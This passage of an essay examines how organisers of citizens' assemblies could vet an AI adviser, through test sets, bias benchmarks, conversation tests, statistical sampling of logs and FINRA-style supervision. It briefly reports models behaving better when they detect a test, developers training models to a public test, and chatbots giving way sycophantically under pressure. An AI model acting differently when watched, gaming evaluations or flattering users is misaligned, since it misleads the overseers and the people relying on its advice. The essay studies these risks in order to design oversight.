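A figure like 80 percent also doesn't show which questions are missing. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, the German study of a chatbot for voters, sorted the 555 questions that users asked before the chatbot began surveying their views. Excluding 138 irrelevant ones, such as greetings, left 417. Of these, 98 were about how the European Union works or how and where to vote, and opponents could quickly approve the answers. But 302 of the 417, or 72 percent, were about particular parties or political topics, where slant matters most. A committee that raised its coverage by approving easy answers would leave the model to answer the disputed questions without approval.

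### What people value in free conversation

The German study also gives some idea of what participants would lose. In the week before the 2024 European election, 331 people talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that had no approved documents. The median conversation lasted about ten minutes. The researchers then interviewed ten of the participants.

Several interviewees compared the chatbot favourably with Wahl-O-Mat. One described Wahl-O-Mat's results as "a wall of text", and another only ever looked at the percentages. They liked the chatbot's short, plain answers and being able to ask what a term meant as soon as it came up. One person who knew roughly what the parties stood for became more interested when the chatbot explained in one sentence how two of them differed.

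Participants rated how much they had learned about the political landscape on a seven-point scale, and the median rating was 5. People without a degree had about twice the odds of giving a higher rating as people with at least a master's. That is encouraging for a mini-public, but the researchers did not test what participants had learned, and the Dutch experiments showed that people can feel better informed without scoring higher. The sample was also left-leaning and young, with a median age of 30. The further right participants placed themselves, the more likely they were to think the chatbot favoured certain parties.

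Some of these benefits would remain if the adviser could give only answers approved in advance. A committee can approve plain wording and a glossary, which the Dutch chatbot had a button for. Comparisons on request are harder to approve, because ten policy options make 45 pairs, and comparing every pair on ten subjects would take 450 approved texts.

Other benefits came from the chatbot's questions rather than its answers. It asked users for their view on each statement, and one interviewee said this made them think about why they were for or against it. A committee could easily approve a list of such questions. Free conversation also didn't suit everyone. One interviewee pointed out that people who know little about politics may not know what to ask, and another, who had already read up on the election, found the repeated invitations to discuss things tiring.

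The interviewees knew that chatbots make mistakes, and all but one wanted to see sources. Yet none of them recalled a specific falsehood or bias, and most trusted the chatbot to some degree, partly because it sounded professional. One accepted the chatbot's recommendations until the interviewer mentioned that the recommendations might be wrong, and only then remembered that the chatbot had never disagreed. Another wanted an outside company to check such a chatbot and certify that it was neutral.

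## Can stakeholders approve the system by testing it before it is used?

An advisory committee could certify an AI adviser by writing a test set (a fixed list of questions), grading the adviser's answers and comparing the result with a pass mark. If the adviser passed, participants could ask it anything, and nobody would read its answers before they did. The committee would be approving the adviser based on a sample of its answers, without approving the individual answers participants receive.

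AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes an early test in which stakeholders graded the answers. In January 2024, American election officials and experts asked five leading models questions that voters might have. Half of the answers were judged inaccurate by most of the expert testers. One competent grader is often enough for a question such as when registration closes, because an election official knows the date, but answers about a disputed policy need graders from both sides.

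In an assembly on rent control, tenants' and landlords' representatives might write 50 questions each. One grader from each side would then mark all 100 answers, and an answer would pass only if both accepted it. An adviser could meet a pass mark of 90 even if the tenants' grader alone objected to all ten failed answers. Such an adviser might well lean towards landlords, because if objections were equally likely to come from either side, all ten would come from the same side only 2 times in 1,024. The committee therefore also needs to limit the gap between the number of objections from each side.

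The gap might instead mean that one grader is harsher, or wants the adviser to fail. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, one group of experts wrote reference texts and a different group graded the chatbots' answers. Some of the graders also graded the reference texts. A committee could run a similar check by mixing passages from its own briefing document, which both sides have already accepted, with the adviser's answers and seeing whether a grader rejects those passages too.

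### How this resembles choosing an expert

Organisers already choose speakers by looking at their record, and then let them answer freely without approving the answers in advance. They could question an AI adviser far more extensively than a speaker, because they could ask it a thousand questions, or the same question in ten different wordings, which no professor would agree to.

But organisers don't need each speaker on a panel to be balanced, because rival speakers can answer each other. An AI adviser has to present both sides by itself.

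A good record is also stronger evidence about a person than about an AI adviser. An economist who explains rent control fairly to a landlord will probably not reverse the explanation for a tenant, and is unlikely to change much by next weekend. Language models have given different answers to reworded questions and to users with different politics, so a model's good answers to 100 questions are weaker evidence about how it will answer the next one. Experts also risk their reputations if they mislead an assembly, whereas if an AI adviser does so, only the people who built or chose it risk theirs.

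### The same request from both sides

Testers can look for political slant by asking for the same help from opposite political positions and comparing the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied this method to 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of rent control and one against. If the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair would score badly for even-handedness. The test also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

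Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66. Anthropic included the companies' standing instructions to their models when it tested Claude, Grok and Llama, but not when it tested GPT-5 or Gemini. It says these instructions can change the results appreciably, which complicates the comparison.

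Later Claude models have scored about the same or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a further improvement over Opus 4.8, mostly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 more often treated one side more fully or added disclaimers to only one of the two answers.

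An adviser can score high for even-handedness while telling each side what it wants to hear, because the score measures whether both sides got similar help. If an adviser wrote Maria, the shopkeeper, an excellent case against the street trees and David, the cyclist, an equally excellent case for them, the two answers would score very well.

The start-up Forum AI found this pattern when it tested chatbots. In *Introducing NewsBench*, it reports that ChatGPT agreed with both "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini engaged with both prompts without endorsing either. Comparing the help given to each side should catch Grok's fault but could easily miss ChatGPT's, since it agreed with both.

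For a mini-public, the score for acknowledging opposing views is therefore at least as important. In 2025 it was 46 percent for Opus 4.1 and 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5. By July 2026 it had reached 75.8 percent for Opus 5 on Anthropic's own website. The test includes requests for one-sided essays, so a perfect score isn't the aim, but an adviser's answers to participants should come close to one.

Other researchers compare different kinds of pairs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares answers about subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and scores tone separately from helpfulness. *Polistemics* (2026) keeps the evidence the same but replaces the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", to test whether the name itself changes how a model treats a party. A rent control committee could do the same with the tenants' union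 and the landlords' association.

None of the general scores covers an assembly's subject in any depth. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs average nine per topic. A model could score 95 percent overall and still do badly on rent control, which may not be one of the topics tested.

### Scoring answers one at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer separately. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, two mildly slanted ones and two emotionally charged ones. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then looks for five faults:

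- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The grader gives a score from 0, for no bias, to 1. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. A committee would find it hard to set a pass mark on this scale, because it couldn't work out from a score of 0.1 how many answers an opponent would reject.

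OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. This sounds like one answer in 10,000, but most people ask ChatGPT about other things, and OpenAI itself attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers depends on how common those are:

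- If 1 percent of all answers are political: 0.01 ÷ 1 = up to 1 percent of them show bias
- If 0.1 percent are political: 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = up to 10 percent of them do

Nearly every question in a mini-public is about a disputed policy, so the relevant rate is the one among political answers. OpenAI's test also excluded web search, which an adviser may depend on.

### Who should do the grading?

Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models as graders. This let them grade thousands of answers, but each company's model was grading the company's own work. To check the grades, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same pairs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, whereas people doing a similar task agreed with each other only 85 percent.

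Anthropic correctly concludes that the models were more consistent than human graders, but this is not entirely reassuring. Two models can agree because they have the same blind spot. And if a landlord and a tenant disagree about an answer, the committee needs to know.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views, while Claude marked such pairs down. An answer like that is neutral in tone but useless to someone who wanted the arguments, and a committee would have to decide in advance whether it passes.

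Forum AI indirectly involved people from both parties in the grading. Former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others defined what a good answer was, and the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86 percent of the time. The judges then graded 12,542 answers from four chatbots, and almost a quarter failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left.

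These results look much worse than Anthropic's, but the two tests used different questions and defined bias differently. Anthropic had warned that other measures might give quite different results. So a committee can't rely on a company's announcement that its model is "neutral" without checking which definition the company used.

An agreement rate of 86 percent also leaves room for a lot of error. Imagine that 50 of an adviser's 1,000 answers are really unacceptable, and that the AI judge is wrong about 14 percent of the good answers and 14 percent of the bad ones:

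- Bad answers flagged: 50 × 0.86 = 43
- Good answers flagged: 950 × 0.14 = 133
- Total flagged: 176

The test would show a failure rate of 17.6 percent instead of 5 percent, and three-quarters of the flagged answers would be fine. Such a judge shouldn't decide whether the adviser passes, but it could still save the committee much of the work. Human graders from both sides could read the 176 flagged answers instead of all 1,000, though they would miss seven of the 50 bad answers because the judge didn't flag them.

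*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) comes closest to the reasoning behind an advisory committee. It defines neutrality by whether people on both sides approve of an answer, and tests this with a large survey. Broad approval was possible even on very contentious issues, and a balanced answer lost less than 10 percent of the approval that a one-sided answer got from its own side. But average approval from either side rarely exceeded 0.70, and the models did significantly worse on charged questions.

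If an approval score of 0.70 meant that each side accepted 70 percent of the answers, then between 40 and 70 percent would be acceptable to both sides, depending on how much their objections overlapped. The system could not then reach my imagined pass mark of 90. But people judging answers for a survey may be harsher than a committee asking only whether an answer is acceptable, so the organisers should try the grading on a few dozen answers before they set the pass mark.

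### Testing whole conversations

Anthropic's paired test grades one answer to one short request at a time. The four accurate answers Maria received would each have passed such a test, but together they gave her only the case against the trees. Graders can see that kind of slant only if they have the whole conversation.

Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built CivicEval to test *CivicChats*, their chatbot about American ballot measures, before it is used. A separate model reads each full conversation and marks it against checklists. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* lists the aims as being even-handed, offering an appropriate amount of challenge and avoiding sycophancy.

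The standard for balance depends on what the user has chosen to do. When someone asks what a measure would do, the chatbot should not favour a side. But users can also choose a mode in which the chatbot argues against their position, and a checklist requiring equal space for both sides would wrongly penalise it for doing so.

Checklists are meant to make AI graders more consistent. *CheckEval*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, attributes much of the disagreement between graders to subjective criteria combined with rating scales. Graders can interpret "How balanced was this, from one to five?" differently, but "Did the conversation mention that developers might build fewer homes?" is much easier to answer. A committee could write one such item for every argument in its briefing document and add a general one, "Did the participant hear at least one point from each side?" Maria's conversation would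 fail that general item.

The CivicChats team has described its method but has not published the number of conversations, a pass mark or any scores. A committee could use the same design, but there are no results yet to judge it by. The team is separately studying whether the chatbot helps voters understand the measures and justify their positions.

The company Vetto has published results from long conversations. A language model played 54 users with different political views. Each user argued with a chatbot for 26 to 30 messages and kept up the pressure until the end. Four other models judged the transcripts, and a pass required a majority. The table gives the pass rates for three of the 11 criteria.

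| Criterion | Grok 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave similar depth to the options it compared | 90% | 96% | 93% | 87% | 85% |
| Kept its position under pressure | 61% | 32% | 32% | 6% | 4% |
| Declined to take a side when pressed | 59% | 19% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

The first row resembles what a test of single answers measures, and all five models did well on it. The other two rows depend on how the conversation develops, and most of the models usually failed on them. In one case, a simulated nurse wanted Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Early on, Gemini replied that there was "no universally accepted answer". By its twelfth turn, it told her "You are absolutely right", although she had offered no new evidence and had only become more emotional.

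These figures probably overstate the danger to a mini-public. Vetto designed its simulated users to be relentless, and most participants asking about parking will not argue for 13 messages. The models also had no instructions to remain neutral, which an organiser would certainly add. The judging was uncertain too, since all four judges agreed on only 55 to 66 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model. Even so, a committee that tested only single answers would have had no warning of the danger.

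Vetto also reports how often a model passed at least once in three attempts. Grok's overall pass rate rises from 72 to 84 percent on this measure. It is the wrong measure for an adviser, because each participant has only one conversation and isn't helped by a better one that someone else might have had.

Simulated conversations can also show what makes an adviser give way. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) has simulated users with the same politics argue both for and against the same proposition, in about 150,000 conversations averaging 16 messages. This separates the effect of who is arguing from the effect of what they argue. For a rent control test, the committee could write the opening messages and have a simulated landlord and a simulated tenant each argue both sides. But the simulated user is another language model, and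 may be more articulate and persistent than the people in the room.

A long test can still be irrelevant. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes 120 simulated election conversations, in which the model responded appropriately 91 percent of the time. But those conversations test resistance to misuse, such as requests for help cloning a politician's voice, so they provide no evidence that the model would explain rent control fairly.

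### The same questions a few months later

*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, an American non-profit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. The researchers asked questions such as how to register to vote and when the elections were, and checked the answers against official state websites. In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, they found no errors in 402 answers.

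The improvement is encouraging but smaller than it looks. The second round covered different questions and fewer states, and at least 79 of the 402 answers were only lists of links, with no statements that could be wrong.

Accurate answers were also often incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers. Both products would have received full marks on a test that counted only errors.

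The links appeared because Google changed its product during the study. Until about 2 February, the average answer was 224.5 words long. Google then began replacing its summaries for election questions with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6 percent of the written summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the links-only answers afterwards mentioned it in words. A committee that tested and approved the product in late January would have approved something that many participants could no longer use a week later.

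### Making a pass last

The organisers can address changes like Google's by retesting the adviser after each one, whether it affects the model, the instructions or the documents. At two minutes and 24 seconds an answer, marking 100 answers takes a grader four hours. The organisers can find that time before each weekend of an assembly, but not every time an engineer adjusts a sentence in the instructions. They could run an automated test after small changes and call in the human graders if the results changed, provided that nobody altered the adviser between the final test and the event.

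Companies' published scores go out of date in the same way. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterm elections, refers to the previous autumn's bias test and gives no new results. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* argues for independent studies that follow models over time, partly because they can reveal policies the companies haven't disclosed.

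Retesting with the same questions creates a different problem, because developers can train a model for a test they have seen. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts from the topics and task types in Anthropic's public test and trained a small Llama model on them to make its answers more even-handed. Such training may do that, but a developer could use the same method to raise a score without improving answers to other kinds of question.

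A committee should therefore keep its questions secret until the event is over, then publish them with the answers and grades. Secrecy is harder if the organisers rent the model from a company, because the company's servers receive every question during the test. Writing new questions for each round avoids this problem but makes the rounds harder to compare. As a compromise, the committee can repeat half of the questions and replace the rest.

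Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models sometimes detected they were being tested, and were less likely to misbehave in those cases. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a newer finding by Anthropic that suppressing a model's internal signs of detecting a test modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Neither finding concerns political balance, so it is uncertain whether an adviser would be fairer to a committee than to a participant. Still, a hundred polished questions in a row look like a test, so the committee could make its questions less conspicuous by taking them from a trial run with members of the public, spelling mistakes included, and sending them through the same chat window participants will use.

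## What can the review of a sample of real conversations establish?

Before the event, a committee has to guess what participants will ask, however well it disguises its test questions. Once the event has begun, the software can save every conversation, so reviewers from both sides can judge the adviser on answers that participants received.

Reviewers can't read every answer. An event like the BallotBot study produces about 6,600 answers, and at two minutes and 24 seconds each, one reviewer would need 264 hours to read them all. Reading 300 would take 12 hours. How much reviewers can learn from those 300 about the other 6,300 or so depends on how they choose the sample and what kind of fault they are looking for.

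### How many faults can a clean sample hide?

Suppose a program draws 300 answers at random and the reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. The adviser may still have made mistakes that the draw happened to miss. If a share p of all answers is faulty, one random answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean sample less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

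(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 clean answers, the upper bound on the share of faulty answers is 3 / 300, or 1 percent. The reviewers could then report with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 66 of the 6,600 answers were faulty. Reducing the bound to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 clean answers and 120 hours of reading.

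The formula does not include the total number of answers. Three hundred clean answers from an event ten times as large would give the same 1 percent, so the sample does not have to grow with the event. But 1 percent of 66,000 answers is 660 answers that people received.

The bound rises quickly once reviewers find something. The table shows what they could conclude about all 6,600 answers from a random 300.

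| Faulty answers in the sample | Best estimate for all 6,600 | Upper bound (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 66 |
| 1 | 22 | about 104 |
| 3 | 66 | about 170 |
| 10 | 220 | about 370 |

These figures count only the faults that reviewers notice. If reviewers overlook half of the faults, a sample of 300 with no reported faults is compatible with a true fault rate of 2 percent. Reviewers will probably notice a wrong number more often than a missing argument, so they should report the two kinds of fault separately.

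### Several answers from one conversation

The calculation also assumes that each answer in the sample is a fresh piece of evidence. If reviewers draw whole conversations, it isn't. An adviser that has misunderstood which plan a participant means will probably get the next answer wrong too, and a conversation that starts well tends to continue well. Survey statisticians allow for this by converting the sample into a smaller number of independent answers:

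effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of answers per conversation and r is the correlation between faults in the same conversation, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (either all the answers in a conversation are faulty or none are). With nine answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4. The 300 answers then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 3 / 88, or 3.4 percent, which is about 225 faulty answers instead of 66. The 0.3 is an assumption, and reviewers would need to find some faults before they could estimate the real correlation.

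Reviewers can avoid most of the problem by drawing one answer from each of 300 conversations. But to judge a follow-up answer, they have to read the answers before it, an average of four in a nine-answer conversation. Reading those earlier answers at 24 seconds each raises the time for 300 answers from 12 hours to 20. Reviewing whole conversations would take 1,020 answers and about 41 hours to reach the same 1 percent bound.

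Reviewing answers one at a time would not reveal what happened to Maria, though, whose four answers were accurate but contained only the case against the street trees. To measure that kind of fault, reviewers need to count conversations instead of answers. Three hundred answers make up only 33 conversations. If reviewers found all 33 balanced, the upper bound on the share of one-sided conversations would be about 9 percent, so more than 60 of BallotBot's 732 users could have heard only one side.

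### Looking where faults are likely

Reviewers might concentrate on emotionally charged questions, because OpenAI's models showed more bias on them, and on long conversations, because models' resistance gradually weakened in long arguments with Vetto's simulated users. They could also look harder at subjects the advisory committee had quarrelled over.

Suppose 660 of the 6,600 answers are replies to charged questions. The table compares a purely random sample of 300 with one that takes half its answers from the charged group, assuming that reviewers find no faults in either.

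| Group | Random sample | Half from charged questions |
|---|---|---|
| 660 answers to charged questions | 30 read, up to 10% faulty (66 answers) | 150 read, up to 2% faulty (13 answers) |
| 5,940 other answers | 270 read, up to 1.1% faulty (66 answers) | 150 read, up to 2% faulty (119 answers) |

Reviewers learn much more from the second sample about how the adviser answers charged questions, and rather less about the rest. This works well if the committee has guessed correctly where the faults are, but if the adviser is weak on routine questions, such as those about deliveries, reviewers could miss it. They should therefore always draw some answers from every group.

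The organisers also need to correct for the uneven selection before they report a rate. If 6 of the 150 charged answers in the sample were faulty and none of the other 150 were, the raw rate would be 6 out of 300, or 2 percent. But 6 out of 150 is 4 percent, and 4 percent of all 660 charged answers is about 26, which is 0.4 percent of the whole. An opponent of the adviser could quote the first figure and its developer the second, so the organisers should choose the method of calculation before anyone starts reading.

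Participants' complaints are useful for finding individual faults, but they can't establish how often faults occur. People complain about answers they dislike or recognise as wrong, but they won't notice most omissions.

### Faults too rare to turn up in a sample

An upper bound of 1 percent is too loose for some faults. An adviser could discredit the event by inventing a single quotation from one side's campaigner. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate such risks from a fairly small number of questions.

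Testers usually ask a question once and record whether the answer was bad. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, instead estimate how often a question would produce a bad answer if asked repeatedly, which they call its elicitation probability. A question can produce ten good answers in a row and still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a bad one.

Some questions are much more dangerous than others, and the worst of 1,000 questions will usually be worse than the worst of 100. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. If the worst question's probability is written as 1 in 10^k, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies k by roughly the same factor. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds:

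| Questions asked | k | Chance that the worst question triggers the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 100 | 2 | 1 in 100 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1.33 | 1 in 22 (forecast) |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 1 in 8 (forecast) |

To forecast, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

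They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful reply to the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model. In a smaller and more realistic test, they generated at least 100 replies to each request and searched them for a telltale word. In that test, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts 75 percent of the time.

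Small risks also add up when no single question is especially likely to trigger a fault. If each of 6,600 questions has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a particular fault, the chance that at least one participant sees it is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^6,600, or 96 percent. A random sample of 300 answers would have only about a 1 in 7 chance of containing it.

An assembly could take 300 real questions from its first weekend, each with the conversation that led up to it, and put each to the adviser 100 times. Nobody could read all 30,000 answers, so a program would have to recognise the fault. That is feasible for a wrong number of parking spaces or an instruction to vote a certain way, but much harder for a missing argument. Jones and colleagues also studied only growth in the number of requests of the same kind. If the second weekend deals with a new part of the plan, questions from the first are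 a poor basis for the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for continuous monitoring, where fresh questions would reduce this problem.

### A lean too small to see in one answer

Unlike approving answers one at a time, sampling can reveal a slant too slight to notice in a single answer. Suppose reviewers score every answer about rent control +1 if it leans towards landlords and −1 if it leans towards tenants. If 55 percent lean towards landlords, the average score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. A reader of any one answer would have no grounds for complaint, since nearly half lean the other way. But over 6,600 answers, landlords would get 660 more favourable answers than tenants.

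The marks in this example have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around their average) of almost exactly 1. The average of a random sample is much steadier than a single mark. Its standard error, the typical distance between the sample's average and the true one, is

standard error = standard deviation / √n = 1 / √400 = 0.05

for 400 independent ratings. An adviser with no lean would produce a sample average more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5 percent of the time, and 1.96 × 0.05 is about 0.1. If 400 ratings average more than 0.1 in either direction, reviewers have good evidence of a slant.

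They could easily miss a true lean of exactly that size, however, because half of all samples would average less than that. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true lean of 0.1, they would need about 784 ratings, or 31 hours of reading. If they read whole conversations with the correlation assumed above, 400 ratings would be equivalent to only 118 independent ones, and the smallest average they could distinguish from chance would be about 0.18.

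An average near zero doesn't prove that the adviser is balanced. An adviser that told landlords and tenants what each wanted to hear would also average about zero if equal numbers of each asked. Reviewers can check for this by sorting the questions by which side they lean toward, before reading the answers, and then comparing the average answer for each side. With 200 questions from each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so reviewers could detect a difference of about 0.2.

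When reviewers find an average lean, the organisers have to adjust the adviser itself, because there is no single sentence to strike out. They then have to draw a new sample to see whether the lean has gone.

### Partial reviewers and partial graders

The average rating reflects the reviewers' leanings as well as the adviser's. A tenants' representative and a landlords' representative who read the same 400 answers may disagree about which side the adviser favours. The midpoint of their ratings is accurate only if they are equally partisan, and either can shift it by exaggerating.

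Mixing in passages from the briefing document, as when grading a test set, gives each reviewer a personal baseline. Suppose that, with plus again meaning a lean towards landlords, the two reviewers give these average ratings:

| Reviewer | Briefing passages | Adviser's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' side | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Landlords' side | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The reviewers disagree about each text they read, but they agree that the adviser's answers are slightly more favourable to landlords than the document is. This comparison is less precise than a rating of the answers alone, because the briefing passages are a sample too. With 400 answers and 100 passages, the standard error is √(1/400 + 1/100) = 0.11, so only a difference of about 0.22 or more could be reliably distinguished from chance. The method also fails if a reviewer can tell the passages from the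 answers and wants the adviser to compare badly.

Automated graders could rate all 6,600 answers in about an hour, and their average rating would have a standard error of only 0.012. That average would still be misleading if the grader were biased. If it marks every answer 0.1 too far towards tenants, answers that really lean 0.1 towards landlords will appear neutral on average, however many are graded.

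People can correct for the grader's bias by rating a random sample of the answers it has already rated. If their marks average 0.1 higher than the grader's, the organisers add 0.1 to the grader's overall average. If the gap between human and automated marks has a standard deviation of 0.6, then with 300 human ratings the correction has a standard error of 0.6 / √300 = 0.035, and reviewers could detect a lean in the answers of about 0.07. With the same 300 ratings and no grader, the smallest lean they could detect would be about 0.11. This gain depends on the grader's marks following human marks fairly closely from answer to answer. If the gap varied as much as the human ratings do, the grader would add nothing.

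### Reading private conversations

People may tell an AI adviser things they would not want a campaigner to read. A participant in a rent control assembly might mention unpaid rent, an illness or a dispute with a named landlord. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions.

Organisers could ask participants for permission, but the sample would then no longer be drawn at random from all the answers. If 60 percent agree and they received 60 percent of the answers, reviewers can draw from only 3,960 of the 6,600. If they check 300 of these and find no faults, they can conclude that at most about 40 of the 3,960 are faulty. They would learn nothing certain about the other 2,640, and the people who refuse may well be those whose questions and answers were the most personal. Making review a condition of using the adviser lets reviewers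 sample from all the answers, but some people will then ask less or not use the adviser at all.

A message such as "I own the bakery on the main street" identifies its writer even without a name. An editor can change the bakery to "a shop", but the reviewer may then not be able to judge whether an answer about flour deliveries was right. Dropping such conversations would bias the sample towards general questions, which are probably easier for the adviser.

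A neutral member of staff could remove identifying details before the reviewers from each side see the conversations, and keep the originals for disputes. This puts considerable trust in one person, but it exposes less than letting campaigners read the questions live.

### Correcting advice that people have already had

By the time reviewers find a fault, the participant has read the answer and perhaps repeated it. If reviewers find three faulty answers in a random sample of 300, the organisers can write to three people. They would expect about 63 more among the 6,300 answers that reviewers did not read, but would not know who received them.

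Once a reviewer finds a fault, software can sometimes search for it in other conversations. If a reviewer sees that the adviser told Maria the plan removes 160 parking spaces instead of 60, a search of the saved conversations for "160" will find everyone else who got that figure, and the organisers can send them all a correction. Arguments that the adviser left out are harder to search for, although a program could list the conversations about parking that never mention safety.

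How much the review helps depends on the timetable. Six reviewers, three from each side, would need four hours to check 300 answers if they divided the work, so an assembly could review Saturday's conversations that evening and announce corrections on Sunday morning. An assembly that meets over two weekends would also have time to review a second sample between them. In a Deliberative Poll with a single afternoon of discussion, participants would usually fill in the final questionnaire before the review was finished, so the review could only help people interpret the result.

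The organisers should also decide beforehand how many faults would make them switch the adviser off. If they wait until after a bad evening, the need to keep to their schedule will give them a reason to think that ten faulty answers out of 300 are tolerable.

### Logs that either side can search

The organisers could also publish all the conversations, with identifying details removed. This would restore the last of the five conditions of vetting, that outsiders can check the text afterwards. The one conversation printed in the BallotBot paper shows that such checks can find faults, since it contains a claim about lawmakers that nothing in the answer supports.

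A landlords' association with 632,000 words to search would quickly find the answers most unfair to landlords, and a tenants' union would find those most unfair to tenants. As on an advisory committee, people with a motive to find fault would be doing the checking, but their examples wouldn't show how often the adviser gives bad answers. Even if only 1 percent of answers were bad, each side could fill several pages with shocking examples. Publishing the result of the random sample with the logs would let readers judge whether those examples are typical.

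Each side could also attach a short reply to any answer it objected to. If the organisers passed these replies on to the participants who had received the answers, the replies would work rather like a delayed rebuttal from a rival expert. Participants would have to be willing to read them, and organisers would have to limit how many each side could submit, because an association with paid staff could reply to hundreds of answers but a volunteer group only to a few dozen.

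Publishing the logs during the event could let campaigners see which worries came up most and aim their advertising at participants before the final vote. Publishing them afterwards avoids this, but comes too late for any participant to benefit from the replies. A compromise is to give the logs to the advisory committee at once, under a duty of confidentiality, and to the public after the vote.

### How American brokers supervise conversations

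Brokerage firms in the United States have long had to supervise conversations that they can't approve in advance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for brokers, requires their communications to be fair and balanced. Its rules have required a registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, to approve advertisements and similar material before use.

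Live conversation has been an exception to advance approval. In 1999 the regulator said that a broker taking part in an internet chat room was subject to the same rules as one presenting to a group of investors, and nobody approves unscripted remarks beforehand. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-06*, published in 2010, applied this reasoning to social media. A principal had to approve static content, such as a profile that stays up until somebody changes it, before it was posted. Real-time exchanges didn't need prior approval, but the firm had to supervise them, which it could do afterwards by reading samples or searching for particular words. Mini-publics make a similar division when they vet the briefing document and let experts answer freely.

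The notice attached conditions to this freedom. A firm had to be able to keep records of the conversations before it allowed any, and had to train the employees who took part. FINRA suggested that firms consider banning conversations that recommended a particular investment unless a principal had approved the content, or using pre-approved templates. FINRA could also punish people, as it did in 2009 when it fined and suspended a principal who had urged investors on a bulletin board to sell a stock without properly disclosing that he stood to gain if the price fell.

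In June 2024 FINRA confirmed in a further notice that its rules are technologically neutral, so they apply when a firm uses generative AI. Its guidance puts chatbot messages in the existing categories. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication and generally needs prior approval, while one that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence and does not. Chatbots fit these categories badly because each answer goes to one customer, but the same program may answer thousands of customers in a month, and a flaw can affect them all.

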